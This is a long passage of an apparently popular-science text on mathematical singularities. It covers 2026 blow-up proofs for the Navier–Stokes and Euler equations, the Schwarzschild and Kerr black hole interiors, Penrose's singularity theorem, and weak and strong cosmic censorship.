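Conservation of energy doesn't rule that out. The energy of the region is proportional to u²L³, so a region a hundredth as wide could move up to 1,000 times faster without gaining energy. If its speed grew by a factor between 100 and 1,000, it could keep up with friction while its energy stayed finite. In 1934, the mathematician Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalised sense that allows them to be rough. Whether any flow could behave in this way remained an open problem for about 90 years afterwards, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

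For a long time, most experts expected friction to prevent a singularity. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Many did believe that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, had one. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found signs of a blow-up. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) recounts that Chen and Hou later proved that a blow-up occurs in such a cylinder, but their proof depends on its solid wall. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that with a wall, the singularity may come from the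 fluid's contact with the boundary, whereas without a wall, the fluid produces the singularity by itself.

### Blow-up with an applied force

In September 2026, an AI system at OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without a wall. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is stirred by a smooth force, one with no jumps or infinities in its strength or any of its rates of change. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. Proof-checking software has verified the argument line by line. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the theorem covers every viscosity above zero, so both a fluid as thick as honey and one as thin as water can blow up.

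The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Its core keeps shrinking, unlike that of a Burgers vortex. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a version in which the core's radius is proportional to the square root of the time left before the singularity. The speed grows at least as fast as the time left raised to the power −(1 + δ)/2, where δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200.

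At these rates, the flow only narrowly overcomes friction. If the time left falls by a factor of a trillion, the radius shrinks by a factor of a million and the speed rises by slightly more than a factor of a million. The product of speed and radius, which must stay large enough to overcome friction, therefore rises by less than 8%. The energy in the core falls by a factor of almost a million because the core's volume shrinks so much.

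An infinite force would trivially produce an infinite speed, so the difficulty was to keep the force smooth. The shrinking vortex on its own would need a force that becomes infinite. Lei and Ren explain that the construction adds rapid oscillations to the vortex. These carry momentum from one part of the fluid to another, and on average they supply the push that would otherwise have to come from outside. The remaining force fades to zero at the point and moment of the blow-up, more quickly than any power of the distance. If the fluid is already moving at the start, the force can also be as weak as one likes throughout.

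### Ripples in stages

Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity out of ever finer ripples. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI-assisted proofs of September 2026 relied heavily on this method. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in a post on a closely related result, a proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force.

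*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes a construction that starts with a smooth flow under a smooth force and adds a much finer ripple, which is very weak at first. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) writes that the coarse flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple has almost no effect on the coarse flow. Shortly before the blow-up time, the ripple becomes dominant and then acts as the coarse flow for an even finer ripple. Infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, like the bounces of the ball in the first chapter.

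Alpöge and Buckmaster's *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* uses buoyancy to amplify small ripples. The Boussinesq equations describe a fluid in which warm parts rise and cold parts sink. If cold, heavy fluid lies on top of warm, light fluid, a bit of warm fluid that moves up is surrounded by colder fluid. Buoyancy then pushes it up further, and the ripple grows.

Each stage also needs a small correction to the applied force. Suppose the ripples add speeds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, while the corrections to the force are 1, a thousandth, a millionth and so on. The speeds add up to infinity, but the corrections add up to just over 1. The real corrections have to shrink even faster than this, because a ripple ten times finer has slopes ten times steeper, and the force must be smooth in all its rates of change. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier proofs did not meet this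 requirement, because each layer had a smooth force but the sum of all the forces was rough.

### Blow-up without a force

Two months later, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up from a smooth initial flow with no applied force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved this for the Euler equations, for which OpenAI's system had found a proof in September. Both November proofs have been checked by computer.

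The Navier–Stokes proof uses a symmetry in the equations. If an unforced flow satisfies them, so does a copy half the size that moves at twice the speed and in which everything happens four times as quickly. Suppose a flow turns into such a copy of itself after three seconds. The copy does the same after three quarters of a second, the next one after three sixteenths, and so on. These times add up to four seconds, and the speed doubles at every step, so it becomes infinite after four seconds. Mathematicians call this kind of flow discretely self-similar. Its shape may change between one copy and the next. Lei and Ren list earlier theorems that rule out, under broad conditions, a blow-up that keeps exactly the same shape as it shrinks.

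Nobody can write down such a flow exactly. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find a flow that nearly satisfies the conditions, and then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. The same idea works for the square root of 2. The square of 1.4142 is slightly less than 2 and that of 1.4143 is slightly more, so a number between them has a square of exactly 2, although no finite decimal does. For a fluid, the proof has to show that the computer's errors are small and that correcting them doesn't create larger ones.

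The second step is essential because, as with Kadanoff's bacteria, a numerical blow-up can be an error. In September, Tao (2026) described a promising candidate for an Euler blow-up that other researchers had found with a neural network. It appeared stable in the computer's calculations, but it still lacked a rigorous proof.

### Why no real fluid follows

The proofs are about the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous at every scale. A real fluid consists of finitely many molecules, each with a definite mass, that share a finite amount of energy. The molecules also repel one another at close range, so they can't release unlimited energy by coming together, as the point particles in Xia's example can. No part of the fluid can therefore reach an infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine, the results have no immediate practical consequences because fluids are made of molecules.

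The equations also assume that the density never changes. Sound is a wave of compression, and it travels faster in materials that are harder to compress. In an incompressible fluid its speed would be infinite, so a push in one place would change the pressure everywhere at once. Constant density is a good approximation for flows well below the speed of sound. The density of water changes by only a few thousandths of a percent in a flow at 15 m/s, and by about half a percent at 150 m/s.

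One can estimate which assumption would fail first. In the unforced blow-up, the product of speed and size stays close to a constant multiple of ν. If water followed such a flow and the multiple were 1, it would reach the speed of sound when the fast region was 0.7 nanometres across, the width of two or three molecules. If the multiple were 1,000, it would reach that speed at 0.7 micrometres, when the region still contained billions of molecules. Water at ordinary pressure would probably stop following the equations even earlier, because of cavitation.

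The drop suggests that a real fluid could follow a singular solution until one of these effects took over. But a drop forms its neck without any help, whereas someone would have to prepare the starting flow for a Navier–Stokes blow-up with great care. Showing that one such flow exists doesn't show that anything similar occurs in a river or a pipe. The unforced proof makes the result less artificial, since nothing has to stir the fluid in a special way, but the fluid still needs a special starting motion.

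Fluid dynamicists who commented on OpenAI's proof in Scientific American in September 2026 expected it to change little. Kovac's article, *What does OpenAI's blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?*, quotes Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, describing its effect on engineering as "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University said that engineers already know the equations are an approximation that is valid only under certain conditions, and that under those conditions they describe the physics well enough. Kovac calls the scenario in the proof so contrived that it almost certainly has no direct relevance to any physical system. A few days before the proof appeared, Tao (2026) had similarly argued that weather forecasters and others who simulate fluids know from experience where their methods work, and that a theorem in either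 direction would not transform what they do.

The commentators did see possible indirect benefits. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech thought the methods in the proof might offer new insights to engineers and mathematicians. Beroz hoped for better simulations, since about half the time and cost of developing a new aircraft goes into building and testing physical models. Schaefer said a clear case in which the equations depart from the physics might help show where the equations are incomplete.

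### One omitted effect at a time

The 2026 proofs show that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations blow up, even though the equations include viscosity. Many mathematicians had expected viscosity to remove infinite speeds in general, as it does at the centre of a draining vortex.

Letting the density change doesn't remove every singularity either. In *On the implosion of a compressible fluid* (2022), Merle, Raphaël, Rodnianski and Szeftel proved that the equations for a viscous, compressible gas allow some smooth flows to collapse inward until the density at a point becomes infinite in a finite time. In the thinning neck of a drop, random molecular motion replaces one singular law with another, in which the neck's width reaches zero even more abruptly. Adding an omitted effect to an equation can remove one infinity but leave others or introduce a new one, so each new equation needs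 its own proof.

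## Whether anything can reach the centre of a black hole

According to general relativity, an object that falls into a non-rotating black hole gets arbitrarily close to the centre, and the fall is short by the object's own clock. The centre is not part of the space and time the theory describes, so the object's path ends without reaching it. Rotating black holes are harder to analyse, and physicists still disagree about what the best-known theorem on the subject implies for them.

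### The Schwarzschild metric

In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild found the first solution of Einstein's equations that contains a black hole. It takes the form of a metric, which is a formula for the separation ds between two nearby events:

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r)c²dt² + dr²/(1 − r_s/r) + r²dΩ².

Here c is the speed of light, t is the time on a clock far from the black hole, and dΩ is the difference in direction between the two events. The coordinate r is defined so that a sphere at r around the black hole has an area of 4πr². For two events on one object's path, ds² is negative, and the time that passes on the object's own clock is √(−ds²)/c.

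The radius of the event horizon, r_s, is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and c is the speed of light. It is about 3 km for a black hole with the mass of the Sun and 12.7 million km for one of 4.3 million solar masses, roughly the mass of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

The formula fails at r = r_s, where the second term divides by zero, and at r = 0, where the ratio r_s/r is infinite.

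A different time coordinate removes the first fault. If t′ = t + (r_s/c) ln|r/r_s − 1|, the metric becomes

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r)c²dt′² + 2(r_s/r)c dt′dr + (1 + r_s/r)dr² + r²dΩ².

Every coefficient is now finite at the horizon. The first is zero there, which means only that light aimed straight outward from the horizon stays on it.

No change of coordinates repairs r = 0. The usual coordinate-independent measure of curvature combines the squares of all its components, and for this metric it is

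K = 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶).

At the horizon, K equals 12/r_s⁴, which is finite and is smaller for larger black holes. Each halving of r multiplies K by 64, so K grows without limit as r approaches zero. The horizon is therefore only a coordinate singularity, while r = 0 is a curvature singularity.

### What happens to someone who falls in

If someone falls feet first, gravity pulls harder on the feet than on the head, and the difference stretches the body. Over a length L the difference in acceleration is 2GML/r³, which equals Lc²√(K/12), so the stretching becomes infinite if the curvature does.

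The table gives the results for two black holes. The stretching is calculated for a person two metres tall, and 1,000 m/s² is about 100 times the acceleration of gravity on Earth.

| | One solar mass | 4.3 million solar masses |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the horizon | 3 km | 12.7 million km |
| Stretching at the horizon | 20 billion m/s² | 0.001 m/s² |
| Value of r where stretching reaches 1,000 m/s² | 800 km | 130,000 km |
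| Time from horizon to singularity, falling from rest far away | 6.6 microseconds | 28 seconds |
| Longest possible time from horizon to singularity | 15 microseconds | 66 seconds |

The smaller black hole would pull a person apart long before they reached its horizon, but they would notice nothing unusual at the horizon of the larger one.

The longest possible time follows from the metric. Inside the horizon, r_s/r is greater than 1, and the time dτ that passes on a falling clock is given by

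c²dτ² = dr²/(r_s/r − 1) − (r_s/r − 1)c²dt² − r²dΩ².

The first term adds to the time and the other two subtract from it, so the fall takes longest when neither t nor the direction changes. Integrating the first term from the horizon to r = 0 gives a maximum time of πr_s/2c, or πGM/c³. A person who fell from far away could fire a rocket to extend the fall from 28 seconds toward the maximum of 66, but not beyond it.

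For anyone who falls from rest far away, the stretching across a length L is 4L/(9τ²) at a time τ before the end. This does not depend on the black hole's mass, so the stretching across two metres reaches 1,000 m/s² three hundredths of a second before the end in a black hole of any size. On the falling person's clock, the stretching blows up like the examples in the first chapter.

Smaller objects withstand the stretching for longer. The force that holds an electron in a hydrogen atom accelerates it at about 10²³ m/s². By the same formula, the stretching across an atom matches this only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds before the atom would reach r = 0. In the larger black hole, the atom is then about a centimetre from r = 0.

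### Why people think the fall takes forever

A falling object can cross the horizon, even though the coordinate t goes to infinity as the object approaches r_s. This infinity is why many people believe that time stops at the horizon and nothing ever crosses it. Landsman (2022), in *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem*, notes that Einstein still called the metric singular at the horizon in 1939, partly because light and matter need infinite coordinate time to get there. Georges Lemaître had recognised in 1933 that this singularity was fictitious, but few physicists knew his work.

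A distant clock measures the time t. If someone falling into the larger black hole sends back flashes of light one second, a tenth of a second and a hundredth of a second before crossing the horizon, the flashes reach a distant observer just over three minutes apart, because light that starts closer to the horizon takes longer to escape. The series could go on without end, and a flash sent at the moment of crossing would never arrive. The light also becomes fainter and redder, its wavelength doubling about once a minute.

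Near the horizon, the distant clock behaves like the first chapter's clock, which reads −ln(T − t) and so spreads the last moments before T over an infinite time. But the falling person's watch shows a finite time at the crossing and keeps ticking.

### Why r = 0 is not a place

Outside the horizon, a rocket can hover at a fixed r, but it can't stop t from increasing. Inside, the t and r terms of the metric swap signs, so r acts as time and everything must move to smaller r. The singularity at r = 0 therefore lies in the future of anyone inside the horizon, and they can't avoid it by changing direction.

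Light must also move to smaller r, so none comes back from the singularity, and a falling person can't see it ahead. *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* (Hamilton and McMaken, 2026) applies this to someone who falls feet first. The person still sees their feet below, but the light reaching their eyes left their feet at a larger r than their eyes are at now.

Hamilton and McMaken conclude that the singularity resembles a surface, rather than the point into which everything collapses that popular books often describe, because different parts of it are out of contact with one another. They show that two people who fall in from different directions lose sight of each other before they could meet there. If their directions differ by an angle θ, each last sees the other at r = r_s sin²(θ/2), where r_s is the radius of the horizon. For two people who fall in 90 degrees apart, this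 is half the radius of the horizon. Even at one degree apart in the larger black hole, it is nearly 1,000 km from r = 0. The distance between them shrinks to zero as they approach the singularity, but neither can send the other a signal in the time that is left.

In general relativity, r = 0 is not part of spacetime. A small enough region around any event looks like ordinary space and time without gravity, which is impossible at r = 0. The metric describes events only at r greater than zero. A falling atom passes r = 1 millimetre and then r = 1 micrometre, but it is never at r = 0.

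"Reaching the singularity" therefore means that the atom's path ends. *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities* (Crowther and De Haro, 2021) gives the usual definition, geodesic incompleteness, in which the path of a freely falling object ends after a finite time on the object's own clock and cannot be extended. The last condition rules out gaps made by deleting a point from an ordinary, empty spacetime, where paths end but can be extended by putting the point back.

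All this assumes that general relativity holds at any curvature, however great, and most physicists expect some quantum effect to take over first.

### Penrose's theorem

The Schwarzschild metric describes a perfectly spherical black hole. In 1939, Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated how a spherical cloud of matter without pressure collapses into one. Each particle falls straight toward the same centre, so the density there becomes infinite. Real stars are lumpy and turbulent, so their particles might miss one another and fly apart again. Leading relativists used this argument against singularities until 1965, when the British mathematician Roger Penrose proved that irregularities can't prevent a singularity once collapse has gone far enough.

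Penrose's test for "far enough" is whether there is a trapped surface. If a sphere in ordinary space flashes all over its surface, one front of light moves inward and shrinks while another moves outward and grows. On a trapped surface, both fronts shrink. Every sphere inside the horizon of a Schwarzschild black hole is trapped, because light there can only move to smaller r. A trapped surface doesn't have to be round. According to *Semi-Global Existence and Trapped Surface Formation for the Einstein-Vlasov System* (2025), a slightly distorted version of the Schwarzschild starting conditions must still contain one.

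The theorem needs two more assumptions. The first, called the null energy condition, is that matter and energy can bend neighbouring light rays toward each other but never spread them apart. Ordinary matter satisfies this condition, but quantum effects can violate it. Quanta Magazine's *Singularities in Space-Time Prove Hard to Kill* reports later theorems that allow for some of these effects.

The second assumption is that there is a snapshot of all of space, infinite in extent, that every possible path of an object or a light ray crosses exactly once. Relativists call this a non-compact Cauchy surface. Conditions on such a surface determine everything that happens before and after it.

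Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out the proof in steps. The first concerns the fronts of light that leave the trapped surface. Let θ be the fractional rate at which the area of a front grows, and let λ measure progress along a ray. Light has no clock of its own, so λ, called the affine parameter, takes the place of elapsed time. Einstein's equations and the energy condition imply that

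dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2.

On a trapped surface, θ is negative from the start. If we write x for −θ, then x grows at a rate of at least x²/2, the rate in the equation for hyperbolic growth from the first chapter. So x becomes infinite by the time λ reaches 2/x(0), where x(0) is the starting value. When x becomes infinite, the area of the front has shrunk to zero and neighbouring rays cross.

This infinity, which occurs where light rays cross, does not by itself mean that spacetime is singular. Senovilla and Garfinkle point out in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) that rays also cross in flat spacetime, where there is no gravity. A shrinking sphere of light in empty space converges at the centre, passes through and spreads out again.

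The boundary of the region that signals from the trapped surface can reach is made up of the light rays that get away first. Once a ray has crossed its neighbours, there is a quicker route to each point further along it, so the ray falls inside the region. Each ray is therefore part of the boundary for only a limited stretch, and the whole boundary is finite and has no edge, like the surface of a ball.

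The assumption about the snapshot rules out such a boundary. If the paths of a family of observers are traced from the boundary back to the snapshot, no two land on the same spot. This would fit a finite surface with no edge smoothly onto an infinite space, which is impossible, just as nobody can press the skin of a ball flat onto an endless table without folding or cutting it. To avoid this contradiction, at least one ray must stop before crossing its neighbours.

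This happens in the Schwarzschild black hole. Rays that start inward from a sphere of radius r₀ would cross at λ = r₀, exactly when they reach r = 0. In flat space they would continue through the centre, but here they cannot be extended any further.

### What the theorem leaves out

Penrose proved that the path of at least one light ray ends. His theorem doesn't establish when or where it ends, and it doesn't cover objects with mass, such as people or atoms. *Radial Gravitational Collapse Causes Timelike Incompleteness* (2024) extends the conclusion to them under stronger assumptions, including a limit on how tidal forces behave near the trapped surface. Under these assumptions, the path of every object that starts on the surface ends within a time that can be calculated in advance.

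Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that general relativity robustly predicts black holes, but Landsman argues that Penrose's 1965 theorem doesn't establish this, partly because it doesn't imply an event horizon. Locating a horizon requires knowing which light rays will ever escape, and a trapped surface alone doesn't determine that. Penrose later proposed the weak cosmic censorship conjecture to fill this gap.

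Penrose's theorem does not imply infinite density or curvature. A path may end because the curvature grows without limit, as in the Schwarzschild case, or because the spacetime was defined too narrowly and could be extended. Edward Witten, in *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), explains that physicists call the result a "singularity theorem" because they presume that paths usually end because of unlimited curvature. The University of Cambridge page *Structure of singularities* suggests "Penrose's incompleteness theorem" as a less confusing name.

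Penrose knew about this problem. His paper lists four ways to avoid a singularity despite the theorem: energy could be negative, Einstein's equations could fail, the spacetime could be extendable, or the idea of spacetime could break down at very high curvature. Landsman adds a fifth, that there may be no Cauchy surface.

### Kerr's objection

Real black holes rotate. In 1963, Roy Kerr found the metric for a rotating black hole, which has two horizons. Between them, everything must move inward, as inside a Schwarzschild black hole. Within the inner horizon, objects can move outward again, and the curvature is infinite only on a ring.

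In *Do Black Holes have Singularities?*, Kerr (2023) argues that nobody has proved that a black hole formed from a real star contains a singularity. He accepts that Penrose's light rays of finite length probably exist, but denies that they must end at a singularity.

In one of Kerr's examples, someone falling in along the axis of rotation points a torch backward. The light is aimed outward, but between the horizons it is dragged inward. In Kerr's coordinates, it keeps approaching the inner horizon without reaching it, however large t becomes. The affine parameter is r, so the ray's affine length between the horizons is finite. For a black hole of ten solar masses with 90% of the greatest possible rotation, the horizons are at 21.2 and 8.3 km, and this length is 12.9 km. The curvature along the ray stays finite.

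Bergamaschi (2025), who reviewed Kerr's paper for a physics journal club, replied that the argument depends on a bad coordinate system, a mistake similar to believing that a fall into a black hole takes forever. The coordinate t becomes infinite at the inner horizon, but the ray has covered only 12.9 km, and in better coordinates it crosses the horizon and continues. Bergamaschi adds that Kerr still raises an important question about how to interpret the theorems.

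Kerr had anticipated the reply. The better coordinates continue the ray into a region built from copies of the empty Kerr metric, and he objects that no collapsing star could produce such a region. He also concedes that such rays are "not counterexamples" to Penrose's claim, because they don't start from a Cauchy surface outside the black hole. His argument therefore depends on rays that come in from outside. Kerr believes that a dense, rapidly rotating star could survive within the inner horizon, where there are no trapped surfaces. An incoming ray would pass through the star and approach the inner horizon on the far side. He admits he has no proof, since nobody agrees on the metric inside such a star.

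Brook and Stevens (2025) applied Penrose's theorem to the Kerr metric. If the metric includes everything beyond the inner horizon, no snapshot determines the whole of spacetime, so the theorem doesn't apply. If they cut the metric off at a radius between the two horizons, the theorem applies and some rays are incomplete, but only because the model ends there, and the curvature is finite everywhere. Kerr's examples therefore don't refute the theorem, but he is right that it doesn't prove infinite curvature.

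Including the rest of the Kerr metric removes such artificial endings. In *The C⁰-inextendibility of Kerr spacetimes*, Gunara (2026) proved that in the complete version, which includes every horizon crossing, the path of a freely falling object can end after a finite time only at the ring. Gunara also proved that the spacetime can't be continued past the ring, even with a metric that is only continuous and may have sharp corners. This doesn't answer Kerr's point that in a real black hole, a star, or whatever it has become, might take the place of the ring.

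Kerr and Kube put the objection more mildly in *Rotating Black Holes, Observations, and Working in General Relativity*, a conversation published in 2026. Kerr now complains mainly that physicists treat the assumptions of the theorems as facts about nature.

The ring and Kerr's surviving star both lie inside the inner horizon, but a real black hole may have no such region. Hamilton and McMaken argue that even tiny disturbances grow enormously at the inner horizon and almost certainly turn it into a singularity, while *Testing the Kerr hypothesis with orbital frequencies* (2026) treats the outcome as an open question. If Hamilton and McMaken are right, anything that falls into a real black hole comes to its end at the inner horizon and never reaches the ring.

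## Whether anyone could observe the centre of a black hole

No one outside a black hole can observe its centre, because no signal crosses the event horizon from the inside. Someone who falls into a non-rotating black hole can't see the singularity either, because no light from it reaches them before they meet it. But nobody has proved that a horizon surrounds every singularity formed by collapse, and the inside of a rotating black hole may be different.

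### Light inside the horizon

The version of the Schwarzschild metric that stays finite at the horizon shows how light moves there. A beam aimed at the centre moves inward at the speed of light, c. For a beam aimed straight outward, the distance r changes at the rate

dr/dt′ = c(r − r_s)/(r + r_s),

where r_s is the radius of the horizon. This rate is 0.82c at ten times r_s, a third of c at twice r_s, and zero at the horizon. At half of r_s it is minus a third of c, so the beam moves inward even though it points outward. (The rates depend on the coordinates, and someone beside the beam would still measure c.) Nothing outruns light, so no particle, radio wave or gravitational wave can get out.

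Light inside the horizon never moves to a larger r, which is also why someone who has fallen in receives none from the singularity.

Dafermos and Luk (2017), in *The interior of dynamical vacuum black holes I*, define a black hole as the part of spacetime that can't send signals to distant observers. By that definition, distant observers can't see inside any black hole. It remains an open question whether a collapse can produce a naked singularity, meaning one without a black hole around it.

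### Weak and strong cosmic censorship

In 1969, Penrose suggested that naked singularities don't form, a conjecture now known as weak cosmic censorship. No known law determines what would come out of a naked singularity, so anyone its signals could reach could no longer predict what happens next. If the conjecture is true, people who stay outside black holes don't face this problem.

Strong cosmic censorship would also preserve predictability for people who fall in. Given a complete description of space at one time, Einstein's equations determine a certain region of spacetime. The conjecture is that, for typical starting conditions, no solution of the equations continues beyond this region. If one did, many different continuations would fit the same start, and nothing would determine which one occurs. Van de Moortel (2025) explains in *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* that a singularity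 like the one at r = 0 causes no such problem, because the equations predict that a falling person's path ends there.

In the Kerr metric for a rotating black hole, the predictable region stops at the inner horizon, but the metric continues smoothly beyond it. In the usual continuation, someone who crosses the inner horizon can see the ring singularity. Penrose called such a singularity "locally naked" because it is visible only from inside the black hole.

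The modern form of the strong cosmic censorship conjecture doesn't imply the weak one, despite their names. Penrose's original strong version did, because it ruled out locally naked singularities as well as naked ones.

### Collapse on the edge of forming a black hole

The best-known evidence against weak censorship came from computer simulations. *Universality and Scaling in Gravitational Collapse of a Massless Scalar Field* (Choptuik, 1993) describes simulations of a simple theoretical kind of matter with a single value at each point and ripples that travel at the speed of light. Each simulation began with a spherical shell of ripples moving inward. A weak shell passed through the centre and spread out again, while a strong one formed a black hole.

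Choptuik then adjusted one property of the shell, such as the height of the ripples, toward the value that separates the two outcomes. If p is the setting and p* is the dividing value, the mass of the black hole just above p* is proportional to

(p − p*)^0.37.

Moving p a million times closer to p* makes the black hole about 170 times lighter, and there is no smallest mass. The review *Critical Phenomena in Gravitational Collapse* (Gundlach, Hilditch and Martín-García, 2025) reports that Choptuik found p* to about one part in 10¹⁵ and made black holes with as little as a millionth of the total mass.

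Close to p*, the pattern of ripples near the centre repeated itself at smaller and smaller scales. Each repetition was about a thirtieth of the size of the one before and took about a thirtieth of the time, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time, as in the Navier–Stokes blow-up of the third chapter. The curvature rose about a thousandfold with each repetition.

At exactly p*, the black hole's mass is zero, so there is no horizon, but the curvature still becomes infinite at the centre. Gundlach and colleagues explain that light from points of arbitrarily high curvature could then reach distant observers, with its wavelength stretched by only a finite amount.

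Nobody could set p exactly to p*. If p is slightly below p*, the curvature rises to an enormous but finite peak, with no horizon to hide it, and the ripples then disperse. In classical general relativity, an outside observer could therefore see arbitrarily high curvature without a singularity forming.

### Hawking's bet

In 1991, Stephen Hawking bet fellow physicists John Preskill and Kip Thorne £100 to £50 that naked singularities could never form from matter obeying the classical Einstein equations (Hawking, Preskill and Thorne, 1991). The loser also had to give the winner clothing "to cover the winner's nakedness", embroidered with a message of concession.

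The bet covered only matter that can't become singular without gravity. Choptuik's ripples qualified because they pass through one another when there is no gravity. Some fluids can become singular without gravity, and *Weak cosmic censorship for the circularly symmetric Einstein-scalar field system* (2026) notes that it is unclear what naked singularities in such fluids mean for censorship.

Hawking conceded his bet about naked singularities "on a technicality" on 5 February 1997. The T-shirts he supplied read "Nature Abhors a Naked Singularity". Browne (1997), in *A Bet on a Cosmic Scale, And a Concession, Sort Of*, reports that Choptuik compared the chance of a collapse forming a naked singularity to that of standing a pencil on its sharpened tip. John Preskill told Browne that a naked singularity might produce a flash or an explosion, and reminded Hawking that everyone already accepted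 one, the Big Bang. Weak cosmic censorship doesn't cover the Big Bang, because it concerns only singularities that form by collapse.

On the day of the concession, Hawking, Preskill and Thorne (1997) signed a new bet on whether naked singularities can form from "generic" starting conditions. They defined generic conditions as an open set, meaning that any sufficiently small change to them still produces a naked singularity. Choptuik's case is not generic, because the slightest change in p removes the naked singularity.

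Whether other cases survive small changes depends on which changes are allowed. In the 1990s, the mathematician Demetrios Christodoulou constructed naked singularities in the same kind of matter and proved that certain small changes to the starting field turn them into black holes. In these examples, the starting field is smooth except on one sphere, where its slope is continuous but changes infinitely fast. Christodoulou's changes were rougher than the starting field. Zheng (2026) proved in *Nonlinear stability of continuously self-similar naked singularities for the Einstein-scalar field equations* that some of these singularities survive any small change no rougher than the original field.

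Zheng's theorem doesn't clearly decide the new bet, because the bet's terms don't define how rough a change may be. The theorem also covers only perfectly spherical changes, while real collapse is never perfectly spherical. Still, it shows that adding "generic" to the conjecture isn't enough, and that the conjecture must also specify which starting conditions are physically reasonable.

### Evidence for weak censorship

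Quantum effects might prevent Choptuik's naked singularity. Tomašević and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling horizons in quantum critical collapse*, calculated how quantum effects in the collapsing matter change the outcome near p*. The quantum corrections grew as the collapse continued and produced a minimum black-hole mass, so a horizon formed before the curvature could become infinite. The calculation is approximate and uses simpler solutions related to Choptuik's. Earlier studies disagree about whether there is a minimum mass.

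Physicists have also tried, in calculations, to remove the horizon from an existing black hole. The Kerr metric has a horizon only if the angular momentum is at most GM²/c. Above that limit, the ring singularity would be visible from far away. The obvious method is to throw spinning or electrically charged objects into a black hole already near this limit. *Three-dimensional quantum black holes* (2024) reports that these attempts have so far failed for black holes with rotation and charge.

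Penrose devised another test, which needs only a description of space at one moment. Suppose the total mass is M and there is a trapped surface of area A, with no smaller surface enclosing it. If weak censorship holds, an event horizon with at least that area surrounds it. In classical general relativity, the area of a horizon never decreases. Once the black hole has settled down, its mass is at most M, and its area is largest if it doesn't rotate. It follows that

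A ≤ 16πG²M²/c⁴.

The Penrose inequality limits the area of a trapped surface for a given mass, to about 110 square kilometres for one solar mass. A larger trapped surface would suggest that a naked singularity would form, although *Cosmic Censorship in the Landscape of SUSY-Broken AdS Vacua* (2026) points out that the black hole might instead never settle into a steady state. Mathematicians have proved the inequality in special cases but not in general.

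The argument fails when quantum effects matter, because a black hole that emits Hawking radiation shrinks. *Quantum inequalities for quantum black holes* (2024) proposes a version that replaces the area with the total entropy of the black hole and the quantum matter around it. All the known quantum black holes in a simplified model with two dimensions of space satisfied it, even where quantum effects were strong. *Action integrals for quantum BTZ black holes* (2026) notes that these include black holes with both charge and rotation, and calls the lack of violations "strong circumstantial evidence". For three dimensions of space, as in the real world, *Penrose inequality for integral energy conditions* (Hafemann and Kontou, 2025) proves a related inequality for spherical black holes that evaporate.

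Hennigar, who helped propose the 2024 inequality, says the result is not a proof. In some known solutions, quantum effects do put a horizon around a singularity that would otherwise be naked. But the two-dimensional test used black holes that already exist, so it doesn't show what happens when a real star collapses.

### The inner horizon of a rotating black hole

Strong censorship determines whether someone who falls into a rotating black hole could see the ring. Penrose found a reason to doubt that they could. Suppose a friend outside sends signals at a steady rate forever. The falling person reaches the inner horizon after a finite time on their own watch, and by then has received all of the infinitely many signals. The signals arrive faster and faster, and their frequency and energy grow without limit. Penrose expected this energy to destroy the smooth inner horizon of the Kerr metric.

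Many physicists hoped that disturbances would turn the inner horizon of a rotating black hole into a singularity as destructive as the one at r = 0, past which spacetime can't continue in any form. Dafermos and Luk started just inside the event horizon, with a geometry that settles toward the Kerr metric, and proved that the metric can be continued past the inner horizon without a jump. This disproves the strongest form of strong cosmic censorship, provided that the outside of a rotating black hole settles down after a disturbance. Mathematicians have proved that it does when the rotation is slow.

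The continuation is very rough, however. Luk and Sbierski (2026) proved in *The formation of a weak null singularity* that if disturbances outside the black hole die away at the expected rates, the curvature near the inner horizon grows without limit. The metric has no jump there, but its slopes can't stay finite in any continuation. Einstein's equations involve these slopes and how fast they change, so the equations don't apply at the inner horizon in the ordinary sense.

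Einstein's equations might still apply at the inner horizon in a generalised sense, which allows infinite slopes if the squares of the slopes add up to a finite total. The functions x^0.6 and x^0.5 both have an infinite slope at zero, but the total is finite only for x^0.6. Luk and Sbierski's theorem doesn't establish whether the total is finite at the inner horizon. Dafermos and Luk report that results for simpler, spherical black holes strongly suggest it is infinite. If that is also true of rotating black holes, a revised form of strong censorship holds, and Einstein's equations don't describe anything past the inner horizon, including any view of the ring.

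The falling person couldn't see the singularity at the inner horizon in advance either. The horizon moves at the speed of light, so light from it would arrive no earlier than the horizon itself. The person might survive reaching it, because a continuous metric stretches a body by only a finite amount, even though the tidal force becomes infinite for an instant.

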